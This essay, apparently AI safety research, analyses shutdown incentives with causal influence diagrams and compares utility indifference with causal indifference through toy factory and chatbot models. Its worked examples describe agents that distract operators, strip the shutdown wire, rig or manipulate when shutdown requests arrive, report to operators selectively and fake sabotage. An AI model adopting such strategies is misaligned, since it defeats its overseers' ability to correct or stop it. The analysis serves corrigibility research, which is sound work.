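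For the other half, suppose there is a path. The proof constructs a model with the same arrows in which the incentive is present. Every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others are stuck at 0. The utility at the end of the path therefore equals D, and the agent chooses D=1 and gets 1. If X had been as it would be under D=0, the zero would have travelled down the rest of the path and the agent would have got 0. So there is an instrumental control incentive on X. (The value of control of X in this model is zero, since the agent already sets X to the best value it can have.)

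If a diagram has no path, no model with those arrows has the incentive, but a path shows only that some model with those arrows has it, which may not be the model at hand.

*MONA* (2025) relies mainly on the first half. It proposes training an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, directed paths lead from an action through every later state to some later reward, so the agent may have an incentive to control all of those states. Under MONA's objective, the paths from an action end at the reward and approval for that step, so the agent has no incentive to control later states. The paper's theorem also states that the agent "has" a control incentive on the state its action leads to directly, but the criterion shows only that it may have one.

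### Cancelled payments and removed paths

The factory's agent becomes utility-indifferent if we add the compensation f (expected R^N without a request minus expected R^S after one):

| First action | Compensation f | Reward without a request | Reward after a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Strip | 10 − (−4) = 14 | 10 | −4 + 14 = 10 |
| Distract | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

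Each action now has the same utility whether or not a request comes. The agent's best choice is to strip out the wire, which is a different kind of failure, but the agent no longer has an instrumental control incentive on the request. Its expected utility is 10 with the actual requests and would still be 10 if the requests came as they would have under distraction.

The arrows have not changed, however. D1 still affects H, and H still determines whether the agent receives R^N or R^S + f. Despite this path, the agent has no incentive to control H, because the two rewards are equal. The graphical criterion can't detect that the incentive is absent, and the incentive would appear if the rewards differed.

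A slightly different compensation rule can restore the incentive to control the shutdown request. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey considers what he calls a very naive interpretation of utility indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the AI would expect once it has reached the state where the button applies. This makes the AI indifferent between obeying and carrying on in that state, but it may still have an incentive to avoid the state or to turn itself into an agent without a shutdown button.

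To see this in the factory, suppose that a request holds up deliveries, so that running on after a request would earn 3 units less than running on without one. Suppose also that the agent can't get at the wire. The naive rule then pays 6 for shutting down after maintenance and 5 after distraction:

    maintain:  0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5
    distract:  0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7

The agent goes back to distracting the operator. If the shortfall were 1 unit instead of 3, maintenance would be the better choice, at 8.5 against 7.9. The agent would still have an incentive to control the request, because it would expect 8.9 if it maintained the factory and the requests came as they would have under distraction. But that incentive would be too weak to outweigh what the agent loses by distracting the operator. With these numbers, the agent chooses distraction once the shortfall is above 2.5 units, and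 the threshold would be lower if the agent lost less by distracting. The 2017 paper suggests basing the reward on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown, which is how Soares and colleagues calculate f.

Instead of matching the payoffs, a designer can remove the path that runs from the decision through X to the utility. Removing either part, from the decision to X or from X to the utility, is enough to eliminate the incentive.

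For the system that recommends posts, Carey and colleagues remove the link between changes in users' opinions and the system's reward. Designers can hardly stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can reward the system for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. Opinions still shift, but the shift no longer affects the reward. This works only if the predictions exclude the effect of changed opinions. One could, for example, train the predictor on users who have each seen only one post.

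The 2019 paper on intervention incentives analyses Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which removes a different part of the path in different cases. The oracle answers questions, such as what a share price will be in a week, and might otherwise do well by giving self-fulfilling answers. A biased coin decides whether people read each answer. If they do, the oracle's reward is always 0, so the state of the world has no effect on it. If nobody reads the answer, the reward depends on whether the answer was correct, but the answer can't affect the world.

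Causal indifference removes the first part of the path, from D1 to H, but only in the agent's objective. Carey and Everitt write the objective as

    E[R^N | do(H=1)] + E[R^S | do(H=0)]

In both terms of the objective, the request's value is set from outside. The agent's first action may still affect the real operator just as much, but it can't affect the request that the objective uses. So no directed path runs from the action through that request, and the first half of the proof rules out an incentive to control it. In the factory, maintenance scores 9 + 0 and distraction scores 8 + 0, and the probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 do not affect either score.

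A causally indifferent agent may misjudge how much it would produce and choose badly as a result, but no such mistake gives it a reason to influence the shutdown request. This is the main advantage over matched payments, which give a utility-indifferent agent such a reason whenever the compensation is wrong.

Neither method covers the variables related to the request. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it. If production also improved when the operator was less attentive, the agent would have an incentive to control the operator's attention and would distract the operator, even though it gained nothing from the resulting lack of shutdown requests.

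### A device that sends the request

Carey and Everitt state that indifference methods remove the instrumental control incentive on the operator's instruction, and cite *Agent Incentives* as showing this. They illustrate both utility indifference and causal indifference with one diagram, in which D1 does not influence H. By their account, both kinds of agent imagine that they cannot affect the request, and the methods differ only in that utility indifference uses H=1, while causal indifference gives some weight to each value of H.

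This matches the factory, where conditioning on H=1 and setting H to 1 give the same figures. But Carey and Everitt also say that the first action of a utility-indifferent agent maximises the expected R^N conditional on H=1, and conditioning removes no arrows from the diagram. The definitions give a different answer when the agent can make the request depend on its prospects.

Suppose an agent's prospects are good or bad with equal probability. R^N is 12 if they are good and 4 if they are bad. If the agent does nothing special, the operator requests shutdown half the time, regardless of the prospects. For a cost of 1 unit of R^N, the agent can install a device that takes over the request and sends it exactly when the prospects are bad. The agent obeys all requests, and R^S is 0 when it does. The expected R^N is:

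| First action | Conditioning on H=1 | Setting H to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 8 | 8 |
| Install the device | 12 − 1 = 11 | 8 − 1 = 7 |

With the device installed, a shutdown request is absent only when the prospects are good, so conditioning on its absence leaves only the good cases. Intervening to set H to 1 overrides the device and leaves the prospects as uncertain as before. The utility-indifferent agent therefore installs the device, while an agent that scores its actions with do(H=1) does not.

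To check for an instrumental control incentive, we need the reward in each case. With the device installed, f is 11 − 0 = 11. The agent gets 12 − 1 = 11 if the prospects are good and no request comes, and 0 + 11 = 11 if they are bad and the device sends one, so it expects 11. Now suppose that the device is installed but the requests come as they would have without it. There are four equally likely cases:

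| Prospects | Request without the device? | Reward with the device's requests | Reward with requests as without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | 11 | 11 |
| Good | Yes | 11 | 11 |
| Bad | No | 11 | 3 |
| Bad | Yes | 11 | 11 |

The last column averages 9, which differs from 11. Since installing the device is the agent's only optimal action, this difference means the agent still has an instrumental control incentive on the request, so the published claim is too broad.

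Raising the device's price would not remove the incentive. At a price of 5, the agent would not use the device and would expect 8. If the requests still came as the device would have sent them, the agent would receive 12 when its prospects were good and compensation of 8 when they were bad, for an average of 10. Influencing the requests would therefore still be worth 2 units to the agent, which is less than the device's price.

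This does not contradict the theorem by Soares and colleagues that a utility-indifferent agent will not give up any R^N to change the probability of a request. They measure R^N conditional on there being no request, and the device increases R^N by that measure. The device changes which cases the requests fall in but leaves the probability of a request at one half. A nested counterfactual detects this change because it keeps the random factors fixed and compares the same case with and without the device's influence.

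The problem would not have shown up under the older definition, from 2019. With the device installed, the agent receives 11 in every case. With free control over the request but without the device, it could get at most 12 in good cases and its compensation of 8 in bad ones, which averages 10. Having both the device and free control is no better than having the device alone. The value of control is therefore zero, so by the 2019 definition this agent has no incentive to intervene on its own shutdown request.

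The device is a version of the coin and the button-pressing arm from 2015, except that using it lowers the agent's utility. Using the arm did not, so an agent that set H to 1 would have been indifferent to the arm instead of rejecting it. Soares and colleagues point out that the problem arises even when the agent's preferred outcome is arbitrarily unlikely. If the chance of good prospects were only 1%, leaving things alone would be worth 4.08 and the device would still be worth 11, so the agent would choose the device even though it would shut the agent down 99% of the time.

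The example also works in reverse. Suppose the operator requests shutdown exactly when the prospects are good, and the agent can give up 1 unit of utility to make the requests random. Conditional on no request, the agent expects 4 if it does nothing and 7 if it randomizes the requests, so it randomizes them. If it set H to 1 instead of conditioning on no request, it would expect 8 from doing nothing and 7 from randomizing, so it would not interfere.

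An agent would not need any hardware to influence the shutdown request. It could report setbacks to the operator at once and keep quiet about its successes, so that most requests came when things were going badly.

The causal definition also makes it possible to trace the gain to its sources. The device raises the agent's expected reward from 8 to 11, and 2 of those 3 units depend on its effect on the request. The third comes from the compensation, which rises from 8 to 11 as soon as the device is in place. This matters for attempts to repair the method, because there are two places to replace conditioning with intervention. One can calculate f with do(H=1) and do(H=0), which lowers it to 7 with the device. One can also score the agent as if the requests came as they would have without the device. The device is then worth:

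| | Device's own requests | Requests as without the device |
|---|---|---|
| f by conditioning | 11 | 9 |
| f by intervention | 9 | 7 |

Not using the device is worth 8 to the agent in all four versions, so the agent rejects the device only if the designers make both changes. If they only define f by intervention, the device still lets the agent swap a reward of 3 in bad cases for a compensation of 7. Causal indifference avoids this problem because it uses no compensation and sets the request by intervention in both terms.

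The claim does hold for utility indifference under an extra condition: whatever the agent does first, the request must be statistically independent of the rewards at stake. The expected reward after a given first action is then

    P(H=1) × E[R^N] + P(H=0) × (E[R^S] + f) = E[R^N]

and it stays the same whichever first action's requests one substitutes. The factory meets this condition. An agent that can build the device does not, even if it never builds it.

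A finer compensation, which depends on the prospects as well as on D1, would also remove the incentive. This is along the lines of Armstrong's original proposal to compare only cases with the same history. Suppose the device makes a mistake 1% of the time, so that every combination of prospects and request can occur. The finer compensation would then be 11 in good cases and 3 in bad ones. The agent would receive the same reward in each case with or without a request, and the device would be worth 7. With a compensation that depends only on D1, the faulty device would still be worth 10.92. But the finer compensation works only if it accounts for everything relevant to the agent's reward that a device might react to, and the designers would have to identify all of that in advance.

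## Does the agent have an incentive to respond to the request?

An agent with no reason to influence the shutdown request may also have no reason to act on it. Suppose the factory's agent earned R^N whether or not the operator asked it to stop, and had no way to distract anyone or reach the switch wire. It wouldn't interfere with the request, but would keep the machines running whenever it was asked to stop. So an operator also needs to know whether the request changes what the agent does.

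The test for this incentive belongs at the second decision, D2, because the agent takes its first action before the operator decides whether to ask for a stop. At D1, the agent can act on a guess about the request but can't react to the request itself. An information arrow from H back to D1 would close a loop, which causal influence diagrams don't allow. A test at D1 would therefore give "no" for every agent, however obedient. To test D2, one fixes the rule for D1 and treats D1 as a chance node, which leaves D2 as the only decision.

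### What the agent loses by not seeing the request

In decision analysis, an observation is material if losing it lowers the agent's maximum expected utility. To check this, one deletes the information arrow and works out the best policy again.

If the factory's agent has maintained the factory, it earns 4.5 by stopping when asked. Without the arrow from H to D2, it would have to make the same choice whether or not it was asked to stop, and the most it could earn is 2.5, by running on. Seeing the request is therefore worth 2 units, so the request is material. After distraction the two figures are 7.2 and 6.8, so seeing the request is worth only 0.4. In both cases the value is the chance of a request multiplied by the 4 units the agent loses by running on after one.

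An agent that could distract its operator perfectly would therefore have no incentive to respond to the request. No request would ever come, so "always run on" would earn as much as "stop if asked", and the agent's reward would give it no reason to follow the obedient rule if a request did get through. The request also does not matter once the agent has stripped the wire, because every rule for D2 then earns 3.

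The agent's first action can therefore determine whether it has an incentive to respond later. To account for this, Carey distinguishes incentives that exist at a decision under every policy for the other decisions from those that exist only under the optimal ones, or only under some. The uncompensated agent's only optimal first action is to distract, so the request remains material. The agent thus has an incentive to respond under every optimal policy, but not under every policy, because the incentive disappears if the wire is gone.

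### Reading relevance off a diagram

As with control, one can sometimes rule out a response without knowing the numbers. The tool is d-separation, a rule for telling from the arrows whether learning one variable could reveal anything about another, given what one already knows. It looks at every path between the two variables, including paths that run against the arrows. The known variables block a path in either of two situations:

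- The path contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, and B is known.
- The path contains a collider A → B ← C, and neither B nor anything downstream of B is known.

The second rule is less intuitive. In the factory, the agent's choice and the wire together determine whether the machines stop (D2 → S ← W). Someone who knows only that the agent chose to stop learns nothing about the wire, but if they also see the machines still running, they can infer that the wire is gone.

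Known variables d-separate two variables if they block every path between them. An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. An optimal agent can ignore a nonrequisite observation. Any other observation is requisite, which means only that it might matter.

If the agent earns R^N whether or not anyone asks it to stop, its diagram has no arrow from H to R. One path from the request to the reward, H → D2 → S → R, runs through the agent's own choice, and knowing D2 blocks it. Another path, H ← D1 → R, exists because the first action affects both the chance of a request and the output. Knowing D1 blocks this path, but only if the agent remembers what it did, so the diagram needs an information arrow from D1 to D2. An agent that had forgotten whether it distracted the operator could treat a request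 as a hint that it hadn't. With the arrow added, the request is nonrequisite.

Memory also affects which graphical criteria are known to be complete. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) point out that a complete graphical criterion exists for problems with several decisions if the agent remembers the important things it observed earlier. A complete criterion rules out materiality whenever the arrows alone are enough to rule it out. For forgetful agents, they prove that some of the conditions in a proposed criterion are necessary, but whether the others are necessary remains open.

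The minimal reduction of a diagram is the diagram without the information arrows from nonrequisite observations. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical cohort, high school affects a student's education, which affects the grade, but gender affects neither. The minimal reduction removes the arrow from gender to the prediction and keeps the one from high school.

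### Responding to causes the agent cannot see

Materiality applies only to things the agent observes directly. The response incentive extends the idea to everything that can influence the decision. A policy responds to a variable X if, for some value x and some setting ε of the random factors,

    D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

Here D(ε) is the agent's decision in that case, and D_x(ε) is the decision it would make in the same case if someone set X to x. The agent has a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

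The response incentive replaced an earlier concept, the observation incentive, which was present whenever the agent could do better by learning X before deciding. Carey and colleagues object that a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken would still have an observation incentive on altitude, because knowing the altitude would help, even though the pilot cannot respond to it.

The older concept can also miss a response that does exist. Suppose the factory's agent sees only a warning light, which the request always switches on. Telling the agent about the request would gain it nothing, so there is no observation incentive on H. Yet the agent stops because the operator asked, and would otherwise have kept running. Similarly, a student's race influences which high school they attend, so the grade predictor responds to race without receiving it as an input. Everitt and colleagues prove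 that there is a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exactly when all optimal predictors treat it unfairly, in the sense that changing the attribute would change the prediction. Designers therefore want to avoid this incentive in an admissions system, even though they want it for a shutdown button.

The graphical criterion for a single decision is that a response incentive on X is possible if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path

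    X ⇢ D

In other words, changes in X must be able to reach something the agent observes, and that observation must be requisite.

One half of the proof shows that such a path is necessary. If the minimal reduction has none, some optimal policy uses only the requisite observations. Under that policy, no change to X can affect the decision, so not every optimal policy responds to X.

The other half of the proof needs more than d-separation. If the request is requisite, the reward may depend on it in some model, but the best choice could still be the same either way. Suppose a request delays deliveries, so that continuing to run earns 6 after a request and 9 otherwise, while stopping always earns 0. The agent does best by running in both cases, so it ignores the request even though its reward depends on it. To complete the proof, Everitt and colleagues construct, for any diagram with the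 path, a model in which the agent must use the information to do as well as possible. They note that a published 1999 attempt to prove the corresponding result for observations skipped this step.

Carey shows that the criterion can still rule out incentives when there are several decisions. If the criterion is not met at D2 when all the other decisions are treated as chance nodes, no policy for those decisions can create a response incentive at D2.

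### Three objectives for the second decision

To compare objectives, suppose the agent has maintained the factory and the machines have a fault that endangers people half the time. The operator judges whether there is a fault, is right nine times out of ten, and requests a stop when they think there is one, so requests still come half the time. For the operator, U is 9 if the machines run without a fault, −4 if they run with one and 0 if they stop. R^N and R^S do not depend on the fault.

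The table shows how much expected utility an agent gains from seeing the request, first when it knows nothing about the fault, then when it has a perfect fault sensor.

| Objective at D2 | Gain without sensor | Gain with sensor |
|---|---|---|
| R^N, whether or not asked to stop | 0 | 0 |
| R^N or R^S, depending on the request | 2 | 0.65 |
| The operator's utility, U | 1.35 | 0 |

The first agent gets a reward of 9 if it keeps running and 0 if it stops, so it ignores the request. Adding a penalty for faults could change this. If running with a fault gave an R^N of −4, the request would be evidence that R^N would be low if the agent kept running, and the agent would stop when asked. But it would still ignore a request made for any reason that R^N does not cover.

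The second objective switches with the request, as in the indifference methods, so the diagram has a direct arrow from H to R. This path has no middle variable that could block it, so the request is requisite whatever else the agent knows. The sensor reduces the gain only because it helps the agent guess whether the operator has asked for a stop. An agent that follows the actual request earns 4.5, compared with 3.85 for one that stops whenever the sensor shows a fault.

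Utility indifference keeps this property, since the compensation f is a constant by the time of D2. After maintenance, stopping when asked earns 9 and always running earns 7, the same gap of 2 units. But the utility-indifferent agent in the factory prefers to strip the wire, and after that it earns 10 whatever it does at D2. So it has no incentive to respond, despite the arrow from H to R. Causal indifference sets the request by intervention, so after maintenance stopping when asked earns 9 and always running earns 5. This gap is the full 4 units however rare real requests are, so even a completely distracted operator would not make the request immaterial.

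For the third agent, the request matters only as evidence of a fault. There is no arrow from H to U, but the fault affects both. The path H ← fault → U is therefore open as long as the agent doesn't know about the fault. Without a request, the expected utility of continuing to run is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 4 = 7.7. After a request, it is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.7, so the agent stops. The sensor blocks the path, so the agent then ignores the operator and keeps running if the operator requests a stop by mistake, whereas the second agent stops.

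Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a proposal of this third kind. The agent maximises a human's utility, which it infers from the human's behaviour. The off-switch game applies the same idea to shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the result: the agent permits the intervention only if it is uncertain about its utility function and treats the human's action as evidence about that function. *The Oversight Game* also cites later work by Garber and colleagues in which private information leads even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. The fault sensor's reading is private information of this sort.

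Uncertainty alone isn't enough to make the agent stop when asked, though. Suppose the agent has no sensor but has looked around and thinks a fault unlikely. With these payoffs, it should stop only if the chance of a fault exceeds 9/13, or about 69%. A request from this operator multiplies the odds of a fault by nine. If the agent put the chance below 20% beforehand, it keeps running after the request, although it is still unsure and the request is still requisite.

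Ignoring a mistaken request does more good than obeying it if the agent really knows better than its operator, but the agent's own estimate may be wrong. An agent that trusted a broken sensor would ignore every request, even though the operator wanted the button for cases like this. Carey and Everitt raise the same concern about CIRL, where an agent with inaccurate initial beliefs may disregard the instructions that should have corrected it. If the reward switches according to the request, the agent's response does not depend on its beliefs about what the operator wants, but the agent will also obey mistaken requests.

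### Responding without obeying

An agent can respond to every request by doing the opposite of what it says. Carey and Everitt's chatbot, described earlier in words, shows how this can be optimal. The bot first chooses M, which is 1 if it manipulates the user, and later O, which is 1 if it keeps talking. The rest of the model is:

    L = 0 or 1, with equal probability
    H = M xor L
    S = O
    U = S × (2L − 1)

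L is 1 for users who benefit from the conversation and 0 for users it harms. The "xor" of two values is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so manipulation reverses the request. Two policies do equally well:

| Policy | User | Request H | Shutdown S | Utility U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey (M = 0, O = H) | harmed (L = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | benefits (L = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Manipulate and invert (M = 1, O = 1 − H) | harmed (L = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
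| | benefits (L = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each policy earns 1/2 on average, the most that any policy can earn, because each stops exactly when the conversation does harm. Each also responds to H, since reversing the request would reverse what the bot does next. Every optimal policy has to respond, because the request is the bot's only evidence about L. The test therefore detects a response incentive, but it does not distinguish the obedient bot from the one that shuts down only when the user asks it to continue.

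The bot needs to know which first action it took. If it tossed a coin to decide whether to manipulate, then forgot the result, H would be equally likely to be 0 or 1 for both kinds of user, so the request would be worthless as evidence and the bot could do no better than 0.

The inverting bot does its user no harm as long as U stays the same. But the user's values might change so that they want to be obeyed, making U 1 if S matches H and −1 if it doesn't. If the bots keep their policies, the obedient one then gets 1 and the inverting one gets −1. Shutting down every time would get 0, so the inverting bot leaves the user worse off than shutdown would. Carey and Everitt call its policy obstructive for this reason.

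The original objective gives a designer no reason to expect one bot over the other. If manipulating users reduced the bot's reward at all, it would respect and obey, and if manipulating them increased its reward at all, it would manipulate and invert. The bot would have a response incentive in both cases.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which builds on Thornley's formulation, distinguishes shutting down on request from not trying to prevent requests, and specifies the circumstances in which its requirements apply. Having a response incentive is a weaker condition than shutting down on request, even when the agent responds in the right direction, because the definition needs only one case in which the request changes the decision. Suppose the factory's agent, with its switching reward, gets a bonus of 6 for finishing a large order, even after a request. On days with a large order,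 continuing to run after a request earns −4 + 6 = 2, and stopping earns 0. If nine days in ten have a large order, the agent ignores 90% of requests and still has a response incentive.

A positive result in a fully specified model therefore rules out only one failure, in which an optimal agent behaves the same way whatever the operator asks. If only the arrows are known, a positive result doesn't rule out even that, while a negative one is a firm warning that the objective gives the agent no reason to respond to the request. Obedience is the further condition that the system shuts down whenever someone sets H to 0, and checking it requires looking at the optimal policies. In the original factory, after maintenance, the reward favours stopping when asked over doing the opposite.

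The response incentive concerns only D2, and S can differ from D2, so an agent that always chooses to stop when asked may still fail to bring about a shutdown.

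## Does the agent have an incentive to keep the shutdown channel working?

If the factory's agent sells the switch wire at D1, choosing to stop at D2 will not shut anything down. The operator therefore needs to know whether, before any request arrives, the agent has a reason to leave the wire in place.

The literature does not define a "preservation incentive". Carey and colleagues compare four incentives, two for controlling a variable and two for observing or responding to it, and none is specifically about keeping something in working order. The closest concept is Carey and Everitt's obedience, which requires S to be 0 whenever someone sets H to 0. They argue that obedience covers two of the criteria in the 2015 paper, repairing safety measures and building only agents that also accept correction, because a request lost on the way never reaches S. But obedience is a property of the agent's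 behaviour, and an agent can have it by luck, for example because nobody is buying copper.

In a causal influence diagram, an agent with a reason to keep the wire has an instrumental control incentive on the wire's node, W, at the first decision. The path D1 → W → S → R makes such an incentive possible. The definition requires only that two expected rewards differ, so one must also check whether the agent does better with the wire or without it.

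The agent with no compensation passes this check. It distracts the operator and expects 7.2. If it distracted the operator but the wire were as it would have been under stripping, it would expect less:

    distract, wire intact:            0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0    = 7.2
    distract, wire as under "strip":  0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−4) = 6.8

So this agent has an incentive to control the wire. It does better with the wire in place, but only by 0.4 units, because it has already made requests rare.

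A designer hopes to find that the agent has no control incentive on the shutdown request, but finding none on the wire that carries the request is a problem, because the agent then has no reason to keep the wire working. Everitt and colleagues point out that their definition of a control incentive ignores side effects, so every optimal policy may change a variable even though there is no incentive on it. For example, an agent that gains nothing from a working wire will sell it if the copper has any value.

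### What the compensation refunds

Utility indifference takes away the small stake that the uncompensated agent had. The compensation f consists of a bonus for the R^N that the agent loses by stopping and a refund of whatever it expects from R^S. In the factory, the agent receives the following after a request:

| First action | Expected R^S | Bonus | Refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
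| Strip | −4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Distract | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The totals are the same if no shutdown request comes, so the agent strips the wire. Soares and colleagues proved that a larger penalty would not help, because the refund would grow with it.

The same penalty makes the agent obey at D2 because the refund is fixed by the time the request arrives. After maintenance, f is 9, on the assumption that the agent will stop. If it kept running instead, it would receive −4 + 9 = 5. The refund therefore offsets the penalty only for disobedience that the agent built in before the request, and the agent bears the full penalty for any disobedience it chooses afterwards.

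This also explains the careless machine software described earlier, which the agent writes at D1 to save a hundredth of a unit of R^N. If it could write the same software after a request, it would decline, because nothing would offset the penalty. A designer who tested the agent only after requests would conclude that it never builds disobedient machines.

The agent exploits both parts of f when it makes the reckless bets described earlier. If a bet would win the agent 1 unit when no request comes, the bonus rises by 1. If R^S ignores debts, the loss after a request doesn't count in the agent's reward, and if R^S counts them, the refund covers the loss.

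One could refund less. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest this for a related reason. They observe that an agent that deleted its compensation would neither gain nor lose expected reward, so nothing keeps the mechanism in place, and they propose leaving a small fraction ε of the expected reward under the new objective unrefunded. If ε is 0.1 in the factory, the stripping agent gets back only 3.6 of its 4 units:

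    strip:  0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4 + 10 + 3.6) = 9.8

The agent still strips the wire. It would keep the wire only if the copper were worth less than 0.2 units.

Without any refund, stripping scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so the agent maintains the factory. However, it can now avoid the penalty in two ways, by keeping the wire or by making sure that nobody asks it to stop. Suppose the copper is worth 2 units and the agent can strip the wire and distract the operator at the same time, for an R^N of 9 + 2 − 1 = 10. It then expects

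    strip and distract:  0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 9.6

which beats the 9 from maintenance. Stripping without distracting would have earned only 9. The penalty for a broken channel has turned into a motive to silence the operator, which is the motive that the refund was there to remove.

### Scoring both cases

Causal indifference keeps the penalty and blocks the second way of avoiding it. Its objective, E[R^N | do(H=1)] + E[R^S | do(H=0)], always includes a request, so distracting the operator does not make the request count for less. In the original factory, the scores are:

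    maintain:   9 + 0 = 9
    strip:     10 − 4 = 6
    distract:   8 + 0 = 8

The agent maintains the factory and leaves the wire alone. With the more valuable copper, stripping and distracting at once would score 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent no longer has an incentive to combine them either.

The test on W shows that the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the wire. If the agent maintained the factory but the wire were as it would have been under stripping, the machines would keep running after a request, and the agent would get 9 − 4 = 5 instead of 9. The wire is therefore worth 4 units to it, ten times as much as to the uncompensated agent, because a request counts in full here however rarely the operator makes one.

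Whether the agent keeps the wire still depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for running on after a request is p units, stripping the wire scores 10 − p, so the agent keeps it only if p is more than 1. At a penalty of 0.5, the agent strips the wire and scores 9.5. It still has a control incentive in favour of a working wire, since it would score 10 if it could have both the copper and a working wire. It strips the wire because the copper adds 1 unit to its score, while a working wire would save it only 0.5.

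No diagram shows this threshold, because the arrows are the same for every penalty above zero. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives. Carey and Everitt write that causally indifferent agents refrain from creating subagents that resist correction. This too holds only if the penalty is large enough, and their formal guarantee allows the designer to choose a penalty that large.

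The penalty also puts a price on upkeep. Soares and colleagues left open how much an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour, and under causal indifference the answer is the penalty times the reduction in the chance of failure. Suppose the wire is old and has a 20% chance of failing before it is needed, and a new one costs 0.5 units of R^N:

    keep the old wire:  9 − 0.2 × 4 = 8.2
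    fit a new wire:     9 − 0.5     = 8.5

The agent installs the new wire. If the old one had only a 10% chance of failing, keeping it would score 8.6 and the agent would leave it in. Once the chance of failure is 1%, no further inspection is worth more than 0.04 units, so the agent doesn't keep checking the wire. A larger penalty would lead the agent to make the wire more reliable and inspect it more often. The designer has to set the penalty without knowing what uses the agent will find for the parts.

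### One agent, two answers

The utility-indifferent agent strips the wire, and the result of the test on W depends on how one formulates the compensation. This follows from a calculation with the definitions.

Suppose first that f is a payment whose size depends on D1, as in the formula from Soares and colleagues. The agent strips the wire, so f is 14. Now suppose the wire were in the state maintenance would have left it in, with everything else unchanged. After a request, the machines would stop, R^S would be 0 and the agent would still receive its 14 units. It would expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 12. Since this differs from 10, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the wire.

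The agent can also be described without the payment, as choosing D1 to maximise E[R^N | H=1], and it makes the same choice. H=1 means there is no shutdown request, so the machines run with or without a switch wire. The agent expects 10 either way, so it has no incentive to include the wire or leave it out.

A third version keeps the payment but recalculates it whenever the state of the wire changes. With the wire intact, f falls to 10 − 0 = 10, and the agent again expects 10.

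| Version of the objective | Wire removed | Wire as under "maintain" |
|---|---|---|
| Payment set by D1 | 10 | 12 |
| No payment, maximise E[R^N given H=1] | 10 | 10 |
| Payment recalculated from the wire | 10 | 10 |

All three agents strip the wire, so their choices among the three original actions don't distinguish them. They would behave differently if they could also leave the wire in place and trick the designers into calculating f as though it were gone. The agent with the first kind of payment would then get 9 without a request and 14 after one, or 11.5 on average, so it would fake the sabotage. The other two agents would gain nothing from the trick. The disagreement in the table therefore reflects a real difference between the designs.

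To predict whether an agent will keep the wire, one has to compare the scores of whole policies, because even the direction of the incentive is not enough. The first agent would do better if the wire were intact, but it strips the wire because the only first actions that keep it bring a smaller payment, 9 for maintenance and 8 for distraction. The utility-indifferent agent of the first kind and the causally indifferent agent with a penalty of 0.5 both have an incentive to keep the wire, yet both remove it. The incentive on W then helps to explain the result, for instance by showing that neither agent removes the wire to escape shutdown.

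### The die behind causal indifference

Under causal indifference, the agent plans for shutdown requests that have no cause. Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) shows how to make such requests real events. Before the operator decides, someone rolls a hidden three-sided die. Two of the sides each have a tiny probability ε. If the first comes up, an invisible mechanism holds the shutdown button up, and if the second comes up, the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent earns R^N if the mechanism held the button up, R^S if the mechanism pushed it down, and nothing if the button worked normally, which is nearly always the case.

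In the only worlds that affect the agent's reward, physical force on the button does nothing, so the agent has no reason to press it or guard it. The agent can see the button but not the die, so when the operator presses the button in the ordinary way, the agent acts as if the mechanism had done it and shuts down. The die must stay hidden because an agent that could tell the die had not affected the button would gain nothing from any action, including obeying.

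Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar scheme in which human spot checks replace the die. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear one. Without this scheme, it gives everyone a wristband to increase its later sales. Under the scheme, a human checks the IDs of 1% of the guests whatever the robot does. If the drinks reward counts only for those guests, the robot's wristbands no longer affect that reward, and it gives them only to people it believes are old enough.

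Taylor's version also weights the R^N case by q and the R^S case by 1 − q. In the factory, maintenance then scores 9q, and stripping scores 10q − 4(1 − q) = 14q − 4, so the agent keeps the wire as long as q is below 0.8. As q approaches 1, the scheme becomes a variant of utility indifference, and the agent neglects the wire again.

Taylor notes that an agent of this kind will collect resources before the time when the button may be pressed and put off important decisions until afterwards, because knowing the state of the button helps it choose. This caution is useful in an agent that might have to shut down, but it might be a nuisance to a designer who wants the work done early.

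### Bets against the operator and backup switches

Taylor then raises two objections, both of which arise because the agent plans for worlds where whether the button is pressed doesn't depend on what people want. The agent treats the shutdown request and the operator's wishes as unrelated, and it will accept bets that make sense only if the two are unrelated.

To see this in the factory, suppose the operator wants to stop the machines half the time and always makes a request when they do. A gambler offers the agent a bet that applies only if no request comes. The agent wins 3 units of R^N if the operator wanted a stop, and loses 1 unit if the operator didn't. With H set to 1 from outside, the operator still wants a stop half the time, so the bet looks profitable:

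    0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +1

In reality, the operator always asks when they want a stop. The agent loses 1 unit every time no request comes, and the gambler can come back every day.

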